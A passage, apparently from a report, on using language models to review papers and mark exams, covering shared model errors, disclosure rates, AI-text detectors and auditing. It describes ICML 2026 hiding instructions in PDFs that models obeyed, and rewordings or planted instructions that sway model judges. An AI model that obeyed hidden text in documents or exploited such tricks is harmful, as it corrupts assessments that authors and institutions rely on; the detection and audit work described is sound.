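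It is not clear why models share errors. They learn from much of the same text, and developers then adjust them using people's preferences between responses. Verma suggests that this adjustment builds in the values of the company and its annotators, and found that several OpenAI models strongly emphasized benevolence and tolerance. That might help explain lenient reviews. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training of a related kind, the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so preference training may not be the main cause of the shared errors.

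None of these correlations come from exam scripts or conference papers, but evidence from those settings also suggests that models share errors. The three models in the OpRaise study often misjudged the same essays in the same direction. In the simulations by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores. If the AI reviewers agreed mainly because they recognised good papers, their scores should have correlated more strongly with human scores, although human scores are noisy.

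The AI reviewers also wrote much the same things as each other, so an author who receives three AI reviews learns little more than from one. On a measure of textual similarity with a maximum of 1, AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 and human reviews 0.81. A stock question about how a method handles something appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1% of papers.

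The difference was much smaller among real ICLR 2026 reviews. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for other reviews. Reviewers who use different models and prompts, or who edit the output, may produce more varied reviews than the simulations did.

A panel also offers limited protection against deliberate manipulation. Li and colleagues found that rewordings that fool one model often fool others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports a similar pattern for changes in emotional tone, with some rewrites changing almost every judge's verdict and others changing hardly any. An author who finds an effective rewrite could therefore win over most of the panel at once.

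### Human reviewers are biased too

Defenders of model judges can reply that people are no better. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that human reviewers may favour famous authors and leading universities when they can see who wrote a paper. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' names reduced the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. Groups of researchers have also cheated by agreeing to review one another's papers favourably.

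Bias alone is not a good reason to reject a model, because the fair comparison is with the reviewers a conference actually has, many of them tired and some careless. A model that slightly penalises less prestigious universities could still be an improvement on a committee that penalises them heavily.

The contrast between distributed and centralised error also has a weakness. Human mistakes cancel out only when they differ, and many reviewers share a preference for famous universities, so adding more such reviewers would not remove it. Human annotators in Kohli's tests did not err independently either, though they were clearly more independent than the models. Across three sets of questions, the measure of independence was 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models and 4.0 to 5.8 for people.

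The reply is less convincing about manipulation. A group of colluding reviewers has to recruit members, get assigned to the right papers and keep the arrangement secret, and any member can expose it. An author can rewrite a paper to suit a model without anyone's help, and thousands of others can then use the same method. A conference that replaced its reviewers with a model might therefore reduce favouritism and still make cheating much easier.

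Evidence of human bias does not show that a model is less biased. Baumann and colleagues point out that there is no agreed measure of a paper's true quality against which to compare the two. This makes overall claims of fairness hard to support, but it does not prevent narrower tests. Howell and colleagues could show a model the same paper thousands of times, changing only the author's name and university, because the model, unlike a human reviewer, kept no memory of earlier requests.

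An institution can measure some biases more precisely in a model than in its human reviewers, and a successful correction would apply to every later case. But authors with access to the same model can test it too, and may find a weakness before the institution does.

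## Disclosure rules and the detection of undisclosed use

An institution can test a model judge for systematic errors only if it knows that someone is using one. Most reviewers who use a model do so on their own initiative, so organisers must either rely on them to declare it or detect it themselves. Few reviewers declare their use, and the detection method least likely to accuse an innocent reviewer finds only a small share of cases.

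### Who has to tell whom

A reviewer or marker can have a duty to tell the institution about using a model. The institution can have separate duties to tell the person being judged and the public.

| Who tells whom | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| The reviewer or marker tells the institution | The institution can check the judgement, and can trace every affected review or mark if the model turns out to be faulty |
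| The institution tells the person judged | That person can decide how far to trust the comments, ask for a human judgement or contest the result |
| The institution tells the public | Applicants can compare institutions, and outsiders can study whether the system works |

A rule can create one of these duties without the others. Under ICLR's 2027 rule, senior chairs may read a reviewer's exchanges with a model, but authors may not. AAAI disclosed AI use to authors by labelling its AI reviews. PREreview's reviews are public, so anyone can see its "AI-supported" label, and Sansing explains that readers can then apply their own standards of trust.

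An institution can't accurately tell students or the public how it uses AI unless its own staff disclose their use. A university may promise that people mark every essay, but if a lecturer secretly copies marks from a chatbot, the promise is false and the university doesn't know. Imperial College London has strict policies on students' use of AI but appears to have no firm guidance on how much lecturers may use it in assessment, according to Daka (2026), in *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*, an article in the student newspaper. A student there might have to account for using AI in an essay, while the lecturer marks it with AI without telling the student.

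### How many people declare their use

Most of the evidence concerns authors, whose declarations are easier to study than reviewers'. The American Association for Cancer Research required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% did, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). That percentage presumably refers to authors who used AI, since the association's detector flagged only 23% of abstracts in 2024.

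Other medical journals have similarly low disclosure rates. In *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts disclosed AI use. The publisher had made disclosure mandatory in April 2024, according to the team's conference abstract, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. In earlier surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers said they used AI. If those rates apply to the BMJ manuscripts, roughly one in five to one in thirteen users disclosed it. The comparison is rough because researchers who use AI may not use it on every paper.

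*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has required both authors and reviewers to answer questions about AI use since 2023. According to HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review*, authors at 13 of these journals declared AI use in 1.6% of manuscripts in 2023 and 4.2% in 2025. The rise could reflect more use, more honesty or both. The low rates also suggest that a compulsory question doesn't by itself produce many declarations.

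Disclosures are even rarer in published papers. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found a statement in 51 of 2,046 articles, or 2.5%. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,000 papers published since 2023 across many fields and found explicit disclosures in 76, about 0.1%. This figure probably understates compliance, because some authors may have declared AI use on a submission form that readers never see. He and Bu also found that AI-assisted writing had grown about as fast at journals with an AI policy as at those without one.

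Reviewers may behave differently from authors, but they have less reason to disclose AI use. Readers can examine a published paper for signs of AI for years, whereas at most journals only the editors and authors see a review.

### Why people stay silent

A reviewer who declares AI use pays a certain cost, *c*, such as lost credit or a chair's suspicion. A reviewer who stays silent pays a penalty, *S*, only if someone finds out, which happens with probability *p*. A purely selfish reviewer therefore declares only if

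*p* × *S* > *c*

If institutions detect one undeclared use in thirty, the penalty has to be thirty times as bad as the consequences of declaring to deter someone who considers only their own interests. Many people are more honest than that, but Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which over half of employees said they had concealed their use of AI at work.

Declaring AI use may put authors at a considerable disadvantage. Matsubara (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that journals rarely say how they treat a declaration, so authors may fear that a well-written manuscript will score lower if they admit to having had help. This fear has some basis, since in the cancer journals studied by Evanko and Di Natale, editors were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before review if a detector had found AI-generated text in it. However, those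 manuscripts may have been weaker, and the detector's results don't show that editors penalised anyone for declaring.

The same study found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use generative AI. Any stigma from declaring AI use would therefore fall mostly on people writing in a second language, which is why PREreview exempts light polishing.

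Unclear rules also give people an excuse to disclose little. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that 35 of 65 computer science conferences have policies on disclosing AI use, and that 29 of these borrow closely from the policies of large academic societies. None of those societies specifies what details a declaration should contain. An author who writes "we used AI tools" has probably complied, although an editor learns almost nothing from that statement.

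### What students and staff thought of AI feedback

Markers have a similar reason not to disclose their use of a language model if students value feedback less once they know a model wrote it. OpRaise tested this in nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Participants read essay feedback written by people and by language models. The models originally wrote three to eight times as much as human markers, but participants struggled to tell the two apart when the examples were of similar length.

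When the researchers revealed who had written each example, the participants disagreed about which was better. Some preferred longer, more detailed feedback, while others said it might put them off. The University of Cambridge summarised this as "not everyone appreciated AI-generated insights", which is accurate but could suggest wider dislike than the groups showed.

Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One worried that a student who worked hard on an essay and got terrible feedback from AI might feel that nobody important had received the essay. Better feedback would not resolve this objection, because these students wanted a person to read their work.

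Some participants thought that people might have more confidence in AI marking if universities called it a specialised marking tool with high reliability instead. This would be a poor way to disclose it, because students who would feel cheated by AI marking need to know that a model is involved, and the label leaves that out.

In a larger experiment, *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each received one piece of feedback from an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model, and guessed which had written it. They recognised the model's feedback only 36% of the time. Those who thought a person had written it rated it more highly than those who guessed correctly, but some may have guessed that it was human because they liked it. Trainees acted on the model's feedback more than on feedback from experts or fellow trainees, and their beliefs about the source made no clear difference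 to this. Labelling feedback as a model's might therefore make students like it less without making them ignore it.

### False accusations

An institution may use an AI-text detector to look for undisclosed use of language models. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written reviews, a conference with 50,000 such reviews would get 250 false flags, each of which could lead it to accuse a reviewer who had done nothing wrong.

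How far organisers can trust an accusation also depends on how many reviewers used a model. In this invented example, the detector finds 90% of model-written reviews, and the number of human-written reviews is fixed at 50,000.

| Model-written reviews | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 250 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
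| 25,000 | 22,500 | 250 | 1% |

If few reviewers break a ban, a larger share of the accusations will be false. If half the reviewers break it, nearly every accusation will be correct, but the conference will still accuse 250 innocent people. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to estimate how common AI use is but not accurate enough to justify punishing individuals.

### Reviews that a model only polished

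Many venues allow reviewers to polish their own text with a model, so a detector must distinguish polished reviews from generated ones. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on this task. Starting from 3,499 reviews written by 2017, they used seven language models to produce others with varying amounts of human input, for a total of 50,156.

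The table shows how two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and the best of the three open-source detectors, Fast-DetectGPT, performed in a test with newer models and varied prompts. The commercial detectors can label a review "AI", "mixed" or "human", and the figures include only reviews labeled "AI".

| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a model, from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
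| By a model, expanding a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| By a person, then polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| By a person alone | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The commercial detectors were very good at recognising fully generated reviews. But under a rule that allows polishing, every flag in the third row is a false accusation. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate at NeurIPS 2025, which had over 75,000 reviews, could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That figure would be right only if every reviewer had written a draft and polished it with a model. If a third had done so, there would be about 775 wrongful accusations at Pangram's error rate, which is still far too many.

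A reviewer's risk of being flagged also depended on which model polished the review. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, though both uses were permitted. The prompt mattered too. When reviewers gave the model the paper, or didn't tell it to preserve the content, it sometimes added new points. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". Those reviewers would have broken the rule unintentionally, so they would do well to compare the polished text with their draft.

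The 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews reported as fully AI-generated probably include some in which the reviewer supplied the judgement. Pangram nearly always labelled a review "AI" when a model had expanded it from a person's own points, as the second row of the table shows.

Detectors have since improved, but the difficulty with polishing remains. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) found that open-source detectors often achieved high detection rates only by flagging human reviews as well. By October 2026, the detector in *SnapJudge* (2026) caught close to 100% of model-written reviews in the same collection and flagged none of the human ones. Its threshold was set for a false positive rate of 0.005%, which would mean two or three false accusations among 50,000 human reviews. But it still frequently labelled polished human reviews "AI". How much rewording counts as polishing depends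 on the rule, so no detector can settle it.

Some people use software to disguise AI text, which makes detection less reliable. Honest reviewers who use it as a precaution can also end up being flagged. In tests by Saha and colleagues, GPTZero flagged 3.0% of polished human reviews before they were run through such software and 65.6% afterwards.

ICLR used detectors more cautiously in 2026. Software flagged suspicious papers and reviews, but the conference acted only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as invented references or false claims. A false positive therefore means extra reading for a chair but does not directly lead to a penalty. But a reviewer who secretly submits a competent AI review will probably escape penalty.

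### The position papers at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS relied more heavily on a detector in 2026, but for papers rather than reviews. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the text substantially themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes.

The organisers ran Pangram on the submissions and flagged any stretch of text that the detector rated more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. By default, each stretch is about 250 to 350 words. They worried that Pangram might flag a long stretch because of a small AI-written part, so they also tried stretches of about 100 words.

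| Share of a paper's stretches flagged | Papers, default length | Papers, about 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| At least 90% | 42.7% | 12.7% |
| All of them | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Shortening the stretches of text from the default length cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% by more than two thirds. This reduces the risk of overstating AI use, but it also makes the detector miss more AI use. When the organisers tested ten papers generated by ChatGPT, all ten scored 100% at the default length, but only seven scored at least 90% with shorter stretches.

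The detector was clearly measuring something real, since none of 159 papers from a similar conference held before ChatGPT's release scored even 50% at the default length. It is still uncertain how many authors went beyond copy-editing, and the answer depends on the setting and the cut-off.

NeurIPS used the shorter stretches and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total. It rejected 77 of these solely because they scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had further grounds for suspicion, such as another rejected submission by one of the same authors. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or made no declaration.

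This last rule gave authors a reason to declare AI use, because it protected those who were honest. A paper with a score of 60% stayed in the competition if its author had admitted using AI, but was rejected if the author had denied it. In most systems, a declaration only attracts suspicion.

The organisers requested version histories for another 123 papers, which scored between 80% and 90%. Each history had to show that the authors had developed the substance before using AI, that AI had added no new substance, and that people had checked the result. Such evidence is much better than a detector's score, but authors who write offline and overwrite their drafts may not have it.

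Saha and colleagues caution against applying their 3% error rate to whole papers. If a paper has 20 stretches of text and each has an independent 3% chance of a false flag, the chance that at least half are flagged is less than one in ten billion. But the errors may not be independent. An author whose natural style resembles a model's could trigger the detector repeatedly, and a calculation that assumes independence would not account for this.

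### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML 2026 used a detection method that does not depend on the reviewer's writing style. The organisers added hidden text to each paper's PDF, instructing any language model to include two phrases in the review. They drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. Software searched the submitted reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was only mentioning the hidden text.

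Reviewers who were barred from using language models wrote roughly 53,000 reviews. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of falsely flagging even one of these reviews at 1 in 10,000. To see why it is so small, suppose a human-written review happens to contain eight phrases from the dictionary. Those phrases form 28 of the dictionary's roughly 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance that the review contains the pair chosen for its paper is about 1 in 500 million. Across 53,000 such reviews, the chance of at least one false match is about 1 in 10,000.

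A detector's error rate is estimated from past human writing, so it can change as people's style changes. ICML's error rate comes mainly from a random draw that the organisers controlled, so it should be about the same for reviewers who write formulaic prose or write in a second language as for other reviewers.

The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and the organisers removed those reviews. They also expelled 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews, and deleted everything those people had submitted. The 506 included 398 reciprocal reviewers, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers tied to their reviewing, about 2% of all submissions.

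The evidence was strong, and all of these reviewers had agreed to work without a model, but the penalties were uneven. The other 108 reviewers, who had no paper at stake as reciprocal reviewers, broke the same rule but lost only their reviews or their place on the committee. Rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the violation. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews, so some people may have lost a paper over a good review.

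The phrases show that a model processed the PDF and that its words ended up in the review, but not whether the model judged the paper or only reworded the reviewer's comments. The method therefore works for enforcing a ban, but not limits on what a model may do. Under the permissive policy, the same test flagged around 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews, but the organisers took no action because those reviewers were allowed to upload papers to certain models and have their text polished.

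### Why the measures disagree

ICML's three measures of model use under the ban give very different results.

| Measure | Result under the ban | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | 1.5% of reviews flagged | Text from a model that received the PDF and obeyed the hidden text |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using a model | Any use at any point in reviewing |
| Pangram | 52.2% of reviews classed as human-written, so 47.8% were not | Text that appears wholly or partly model-written |

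The hidden phrases were bound to miss most use. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time. Correcting for a 20% failure rate would raise the detected 1.5% only to about 1.9%. Most of the gap must therefore come from reviewers who never gave a model the PDF, found the hidden text, or rewrote the model's output. The method was public for almost the whole reviewing period, and Agarwal and colleagues expected it to catch only some of the most careless cases.

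The survey excluded the 506 reviewers caught by the hidden phrases. About 10,900 reviewers worked under the ban, so including those 506 would raise the admitted rate by at most four percentage points. Another 124 respondents said they weren't sure which policy had applied to them. Some may have forgotten in the two months since reviewing ended, and others may have preferred not to say.

The gap between the survey and Pangram is harder to explain. A reviewer who used a model for one review out of five counts fully in the survey but adds only one review to Pangram's count, so Pangram's figure should be lower than the survey's, yet it is about twice as high. Ordinary false positives are unlikely to explain this, because Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews that Saha and colleagues tested. Polishing doesn't easily explain it either, because Pangram classed 74.7% of polished human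 reviews as human-written in the same tests.

The most likely explanation is that many more than 22.5% of reviewers broke the ban and some of them either didn't answer the survey or didn't admit it. The size of the difference is uncertain because Pangram's figure comes from a sample of a few hundred reviews, and the true share of human-written reviews could plausibly be between 46% and 58%. Newer models may also polish text more heavily than those in the tests. Only evidence from the hidden phrases could justify punishing an individual reviewer.

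Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted a prohibited use, most commonly having a model brainstorm feedback, questions or edge cases (24.2%). This rate is higher than the one under the ban, but the two figures measure breaches of different rules, and people may admit more readily to going a little too far than to ignoring a ban. The difference therefore doesn't show that limited permission leads to more misconduct.

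One reviewer told Kim and colleagues about sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". No detector could have found this influence, because the reviewer might have written every word of the review.

### Bans, declarations and an official tool

A ban is clear, but a conference that enforced one with detectors would have to choose which errors to accept. Pangram would miss about three quarters of polished reviews. GPTZero would miss only 10.5%, but it would also label 1% of purely human reviews "AI", or 500 out of 50,000.

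ICML's hidden phrases avoid false accusations, but some survey respondents called the method "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. It may still be worth using, since it takes little effort and deters people from pasting in a model's review unread. Organisers should not take a low number of detected cases as evidence that most reviewers followed the rules.

Kim and colleagues asked respondents whether their preferred policy would change if reviewers didn't fully comply. Only 29 of the 723 who answered said it would. Some of those 29 wanted a complete ban, while others argued that unenforceable rules mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

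Declarations can help honest reviewers if declaring is safe, but they don't catch dishonest ones. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers describe what they did, for example using a model to help verify a particular theorem. An area chair could then ask whether the reviewer had checked the result. A bare statement that the reviewer used AI gives the chair nothing to check. ICLR's demand for the reviewer's original assessment gives chairs more to check. A determined cheat could fabricate the original, but that takes effort, which they were probably using the model to avoid.

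An institution can encourage declarations by giving reviewers less to lose by declaring, which is likely to work better than relying on severe penalties that it can seldom impose. It could promise that permitted and declared use will not affect a reviewer's standing, and reserve sanctions for false declarations and bad reviews.

The third option is an official tool that logs its use, as in the NeurIPS experiment. Survey respondents at ICML repeatedly proposed one. Hoch (2025) explains in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* that publishers such as PLOS restrict reviewers' use of AI while exploring tools of their own because a publisher can run its own tool in a controlled environment, where unpublished papers don't end up in training data. A log would also show whether the model supplied the criticism or only the wording, which detectors cannot determine.

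The main weakness of logging is that reviewers can still use another model privately, so an empty log doesn't prove that someone worked alone. Logging may even drive them to do so, because a reviewer who needs help with basic background may not want a senior colleague to read the questions. The anonymised logs at NeurIPS suit research, but organisers who want to discipline reviewers need to know whose log they are reading. Organisers should tell reviewers in advance what the log is for and who may open it.

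An official tool would probably be most useful for marking, because detectors cannot analyse a mark that comes without any text. A marking system could require examiners to enter their own mark before seeing the model's, and record both marks and any later change. The exam board or university could then see how often examiners changed their marks towards the model's, although an examiner could still consult a different model at home.

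## Auditing a model judge

An institution that runs its own model judge can audit it by testing it systematically for errors. Suppose an exam board uses a model to give each of 10,000 essays a mark out of 100. A full audit would have six steps.

| Step | What it can find |
|---|---|
| Fix the version of the model, the prompt and the supporting software | Changes in marks that come from the system and not from the students |
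| Log every input and output | Which essays a fault affected, and where in the process it arose |
| Have people re-mark a random sample without seeing the model's marks | Marks that are too high or too low on average, or too close to the middle |
| Compare the errors for different groups of students | Errors that fall mainly on one group |
| Run adversarial tests, which feed the judge work built to expose its weaknesses | Tricks that raise a mark without improving the essay |
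| Repeat the tests after every change | Faults that an update introduced |

### Fixing the version and keeping logs

Audit results apply only to the system the auditors tested. A company may update a model without changing its name, so the board should use a dated version if the company offers one. The board should also record the prompt, the rubric, the settings and any software that prepares the essays. In early tests for AAAI, Biswas and colleagues found that the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so they added a program that converts each paper to text. Replacing a program like that could change the reviews even if the model stayed the same.

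English exam boards already use seeds, which are answers with agreed marks, to check human examiners. A board could also use them to detect changes in a model. It would have the model mark the same 100 seed essays several times to learn how much its marks normally vary, then repeat this every day. If the average moved by two marks overnight, something in the system would have changed, though steady marks would not show that the model was marking accurately.

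A useful log records the exact input, the full output, the model version and any later change by a person. AAAI's system saved the results of every stage, so the researchers could see that some final reviews had left out problems the model had already found. Logging can also preserve confidentiality. Under its agreement with AAAI, OpenAI kept no record of the papers or reviews, so only the conference had the logs.

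AAAI also ran the first 30% of papers through the main stages and had people inspect the results before it processed the rest. If they had found a serious fault, the organisers could have corrected it before any author saw a review.

### Re-marking a random sample

The board next picks 400 essays at random and has people mark them without seeing the model's marks. Subtracting each human mark from the model's mark gives 400 differences, and their average is an estimate of the model's bias. If the differences have a standard deviation *s*, the 95% margin of error for *n* essays is about

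1.96 × *s* / √*n*

With a standard deviation of 8 marks, the margin is 1.96 × 8/20, or about 0.8 marks. If the model's marks average three higher than these examiners' marks, its true bias relative to them is probably between 2.2 and 3.8 marks. Halving the margin would take 1,600 essays.

The choice of examiners matters as much as the number of essays. If one harsh examiner re-marked all 400, a fair model would look generous, and a larger sample would not correct this. The board should share the essays among many examiners and have two of them mark some of the same essays, to measure how much examiners disagree. It should also check the highest and lowest marks separately, because a model that marks weak essays too high and strong essays too low can have an average bias of zero.

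Texas has published one of the most detailed evaluations of this kind. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the state's automated engine scored 9.69 million short answers and essays in that spring's reading and writing tests. Human scorers rescored a random sample of about 10% without seeing the engine's scores. People also scored other answers that were unusual or that the engine had scored with low confidence. Whenever a person scored an answer, the human score became final.

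The contractor, Cambium, checked the results daily against fixed limits. On short answers, the engine's rate of exact agreement with people could be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which two people agreed. The average scores from the engine and from people also had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of each other. In the random sample, every question met the limits for its reported scores. One two-point question for third-graders came close to failing, with an average score of 0.91 from the engine and 0.81 from people. Fixed limits stop auditors from excusing a bad result after they have seen it, but a question can pass even when the engine makes a small systematic error in scoring it.

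A random sample can reveal faults only in the work it draws from. The Texas engine automatically gave zero to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays that mostly copied the passage or the question, and it sent none of these to human scorers. About 16% of third-grade essays received these automatic zeros. Most of the zeros were probably right, but if the copying rule wrongly gave zeros to pupils who had quoted a lot, the random sample could not have shown it. A board should therefore include some automatic zeros in its sample.

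The sample can also show whether a system is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. In Texas, the engine agreed exactly with people on 87.1% of short answers in the random sample but on only 72.5% of those it had flagged as low-confidence. Human scorers also agreed with each other less often on the flagged answers, so some were simply hard to score.

### Why appeals are not a random sample

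Critics of the Texas engine often cite rescoring results. In 2025 the Dallas school district asked for 5,420 tests to be rescored, and 35% of the scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). But a rescored test cannot lose points, and a district pays the $50 fee only if the score stays the same, so districts have good reason to pick the tests most likely to improve.

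Some scores would go up even if the engine had no bias and the districts chose tests at random. In the 2024 data, two human scorers gave different scores to about a quarter of the two-point answers. If the second score was equally likely to be higher or lower, a new scorer would raise the score on about one answer in eight.

Rescoring also can't easily show whether the engine or people make more mistakes. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that of more than 13,300 reading scores Texas raised in 2026, computers had originally graded 58% and people 42%. People score only about a quarter of all answers, but their larger share of the raised scores may be because they score many of the hardest ones. Comparing the two would also require knowing how many rescoring requests concerned each.

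Auditors can still use rescoring requests to decide where to look. In Dallas in 2025, scores rose on 85% of about 450 rescored third-grade tests, far above the district's overall rate. Selection might explain some of the difference, but a gap this large justifies a separate random sample of third-grade tests.

### Separate samples for groups of students

Suppose 5% of the exam board's students write in a second language. A random sample of 400 essays would include about 20 of theirs, and the margin of error for this group would be 1.96 × 8/√20, or 3.5 marks. The model could mark these students three marks too low without the audit giving clear evidence of it.

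To narrow the margin to 0.8 marks by enlarging the general sample, the board would have to re-mark 8,000 of its 10,000 essays. Drawing about 380 more essays from this group alone would take far less re-marking. The board would then need to weight the group at its true share of 5% when calculating the overall bias, or the extra essays would distort the average.

Testing many groups creates false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After an alarm, the board should draw a fresh sample from the affected group before concluding that the model is biased.

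The Texas sample was large enough to compare groups without extra sampling, with about 217,000 answers from pupils still learning English. The engine met the limits for every group on essays and one-point answers. Of the eight two-point questions, it missed the limits on one for boys and on one for pupils learning English. Most exam boards and universities will have far less data. Comparisons with human marks also can't reveal a prejudice that the human markers share.

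### What a random sample misses

Random samples are good for measuring common errors but often miss rare ones. Suppose ten students out of 10,000 have discovered a trick that raises their marks. If the board re-marks 300 essays, each of the ten has a 97% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all ten escape is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the sample has only a 26% chance of including any of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the board would have to re-mark about 2,600 essays.

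An examiner who re-marks one of these essays may still not notice anything unusual. If the differences between model and human marks follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 8, the model will give about seven ordinary essays in 300 at least 16 marks too many. An essay that gained 16 marks from a trick would not stand out from these.

The scoring fault in Massachusetts in 2025 shows how averages can hide serious errors. It affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to Briefly's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a summary of a Boston.com report. People rescored a tenth of the essays. If that tenth was a random sample, it should have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. One essay in Lowell received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6. Even if all 140 had been scored six points too low, the average for the 75,000 rescored essays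 would have been only about 0.01 points too low. Auditors would have had to look for large differences between the human and machine scores on individual essays to find the fault.

The contractor later re-examined random batches of essays. Such checks can show that a fault isn't widespread, but not that it is gone. If a random sample of *n* essays contains no faulty ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. With a clean sample of 300, up to about 1% of essays could be faulty, or 100 out of 10,000.

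Most tricks aim to raise marks, so auditors are more likely to find them if they re-mark the highest-scoring essays. If ten students used a trick and all finished in the top 500, re-marking a random 300 of those 500 would almost certainly include at least one of their essays. Christodoulou and Wheadon describe a similar practice at No More Marking, where after every assessment Christodoulou reviews the best and worst essays and those on which people and AI disagree most. Re-marking only the top essays would miss a student who used a trick to turn a fail into a bare pass, so a board also needs a random sample.

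### Planted cases and adversarial tests

Auditors can also create the rare cases themselves. They might take 50 ordinary essays and make a second version of each, with one change that should not affect the mark, such as padding, a hidden instruction, a more confident tone or a different student's name. The model then marks both versions. The auditors don't have to decide what mark each essay deserves, because both versions should get the same mark.

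These tests are also more precise than human re-marking, because two marks from the same model usually differ less than a model's mark and a person's do. If the standard deviation of the differences is 3 marks instead of 8, then 50 pairs of essays give a margin of error of about 0.8 marks, the same as having people re-mark 400 essays.

The audit should also include changes that ought to affect the mark. A model that gave every essay 60 would pass every test that uses irrelevant changes, but it would fail a test in which the auditors deleted half of an argument, because its mark would stay the same. AAAI's test with errors planted in papers was of this kind, and it could show that the full system worked better than a single prompt.

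However, GPT-5.4 planted those errors, and GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company, had to find them. The two models may classify similar things as mistakes. Authors' own mistakes could be harder to find.

Adversarial tests find only the weaknesses that someone thinks to test for. Christodoulou has looked for a systematic way to get an undeserved top mark from No More Marking's AI judges and has found none. This is mildly reassuring, but thousands of students have more time and a stronger reason to look. Some tricks are also hard to think of, such as the small rewordings that raised model reviewers' scores in the study by Li and colleagues.

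A board could invite students and researchers to attack the system before the exam and pay them for every trick that works. It could also have another model generate and test thousands of variations. Some test cases should stay secret from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the system to pass those cases without removing the underlying weakness.

Auditors can also look for problems without human marks or planted cases. Christodoulou and Wheadon check whether children's writing, as judged by AI, improves with age as earlier research would predict, and whether a child's results in one session correlate with those in the next. A sudden jump in one school's results would be a good reason to read the essays, though it would not prove cheating.

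### Repeating the audit

Seeds and planted cases are easy to rerun, so a board can repeat them after every small change to the prompt. A new model needs the full audit, including human re-marking.

While the 2024 results were still being prepared, Cambium retrained Texas's scoring engine on human scores from that spring's random sample and then rescored every answer. Tests of the original version would therefore have been weak evidence about the final scores. Cambium tested the new version on answers it had held back from training, and later on the whole random sample. On one tenth-grade question, the engine's rate of exact agreement was 7.1 percentage points below the human rate in the first test, which was outside the limit, but 4.6 points below in the second, which was within it. The held-back answers came from the early part of the sample, so a board should not draw conclusions from early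 essays alone.

Even an unchanged model needs regular testing, because teachers and pupils adapt to it. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that if an AI gives higher marks to long-winded writing, teachers will eventually teach pupils to be long-winded. The model's marks might then become less valid every year, even though its software stayed the same.

A failed audit is useful only if the institution can do without the model. New Hampshire usually has a computer score most essays in its state tests and sends between 15% and 25% to people. In 2024 it switched to human scoring for a year, as Gibson (2024) reported in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*. An exam board that had let its trained examiners go would find it much harder to switch.

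### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's law on hiring software offers a useful precedent. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to select or score job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

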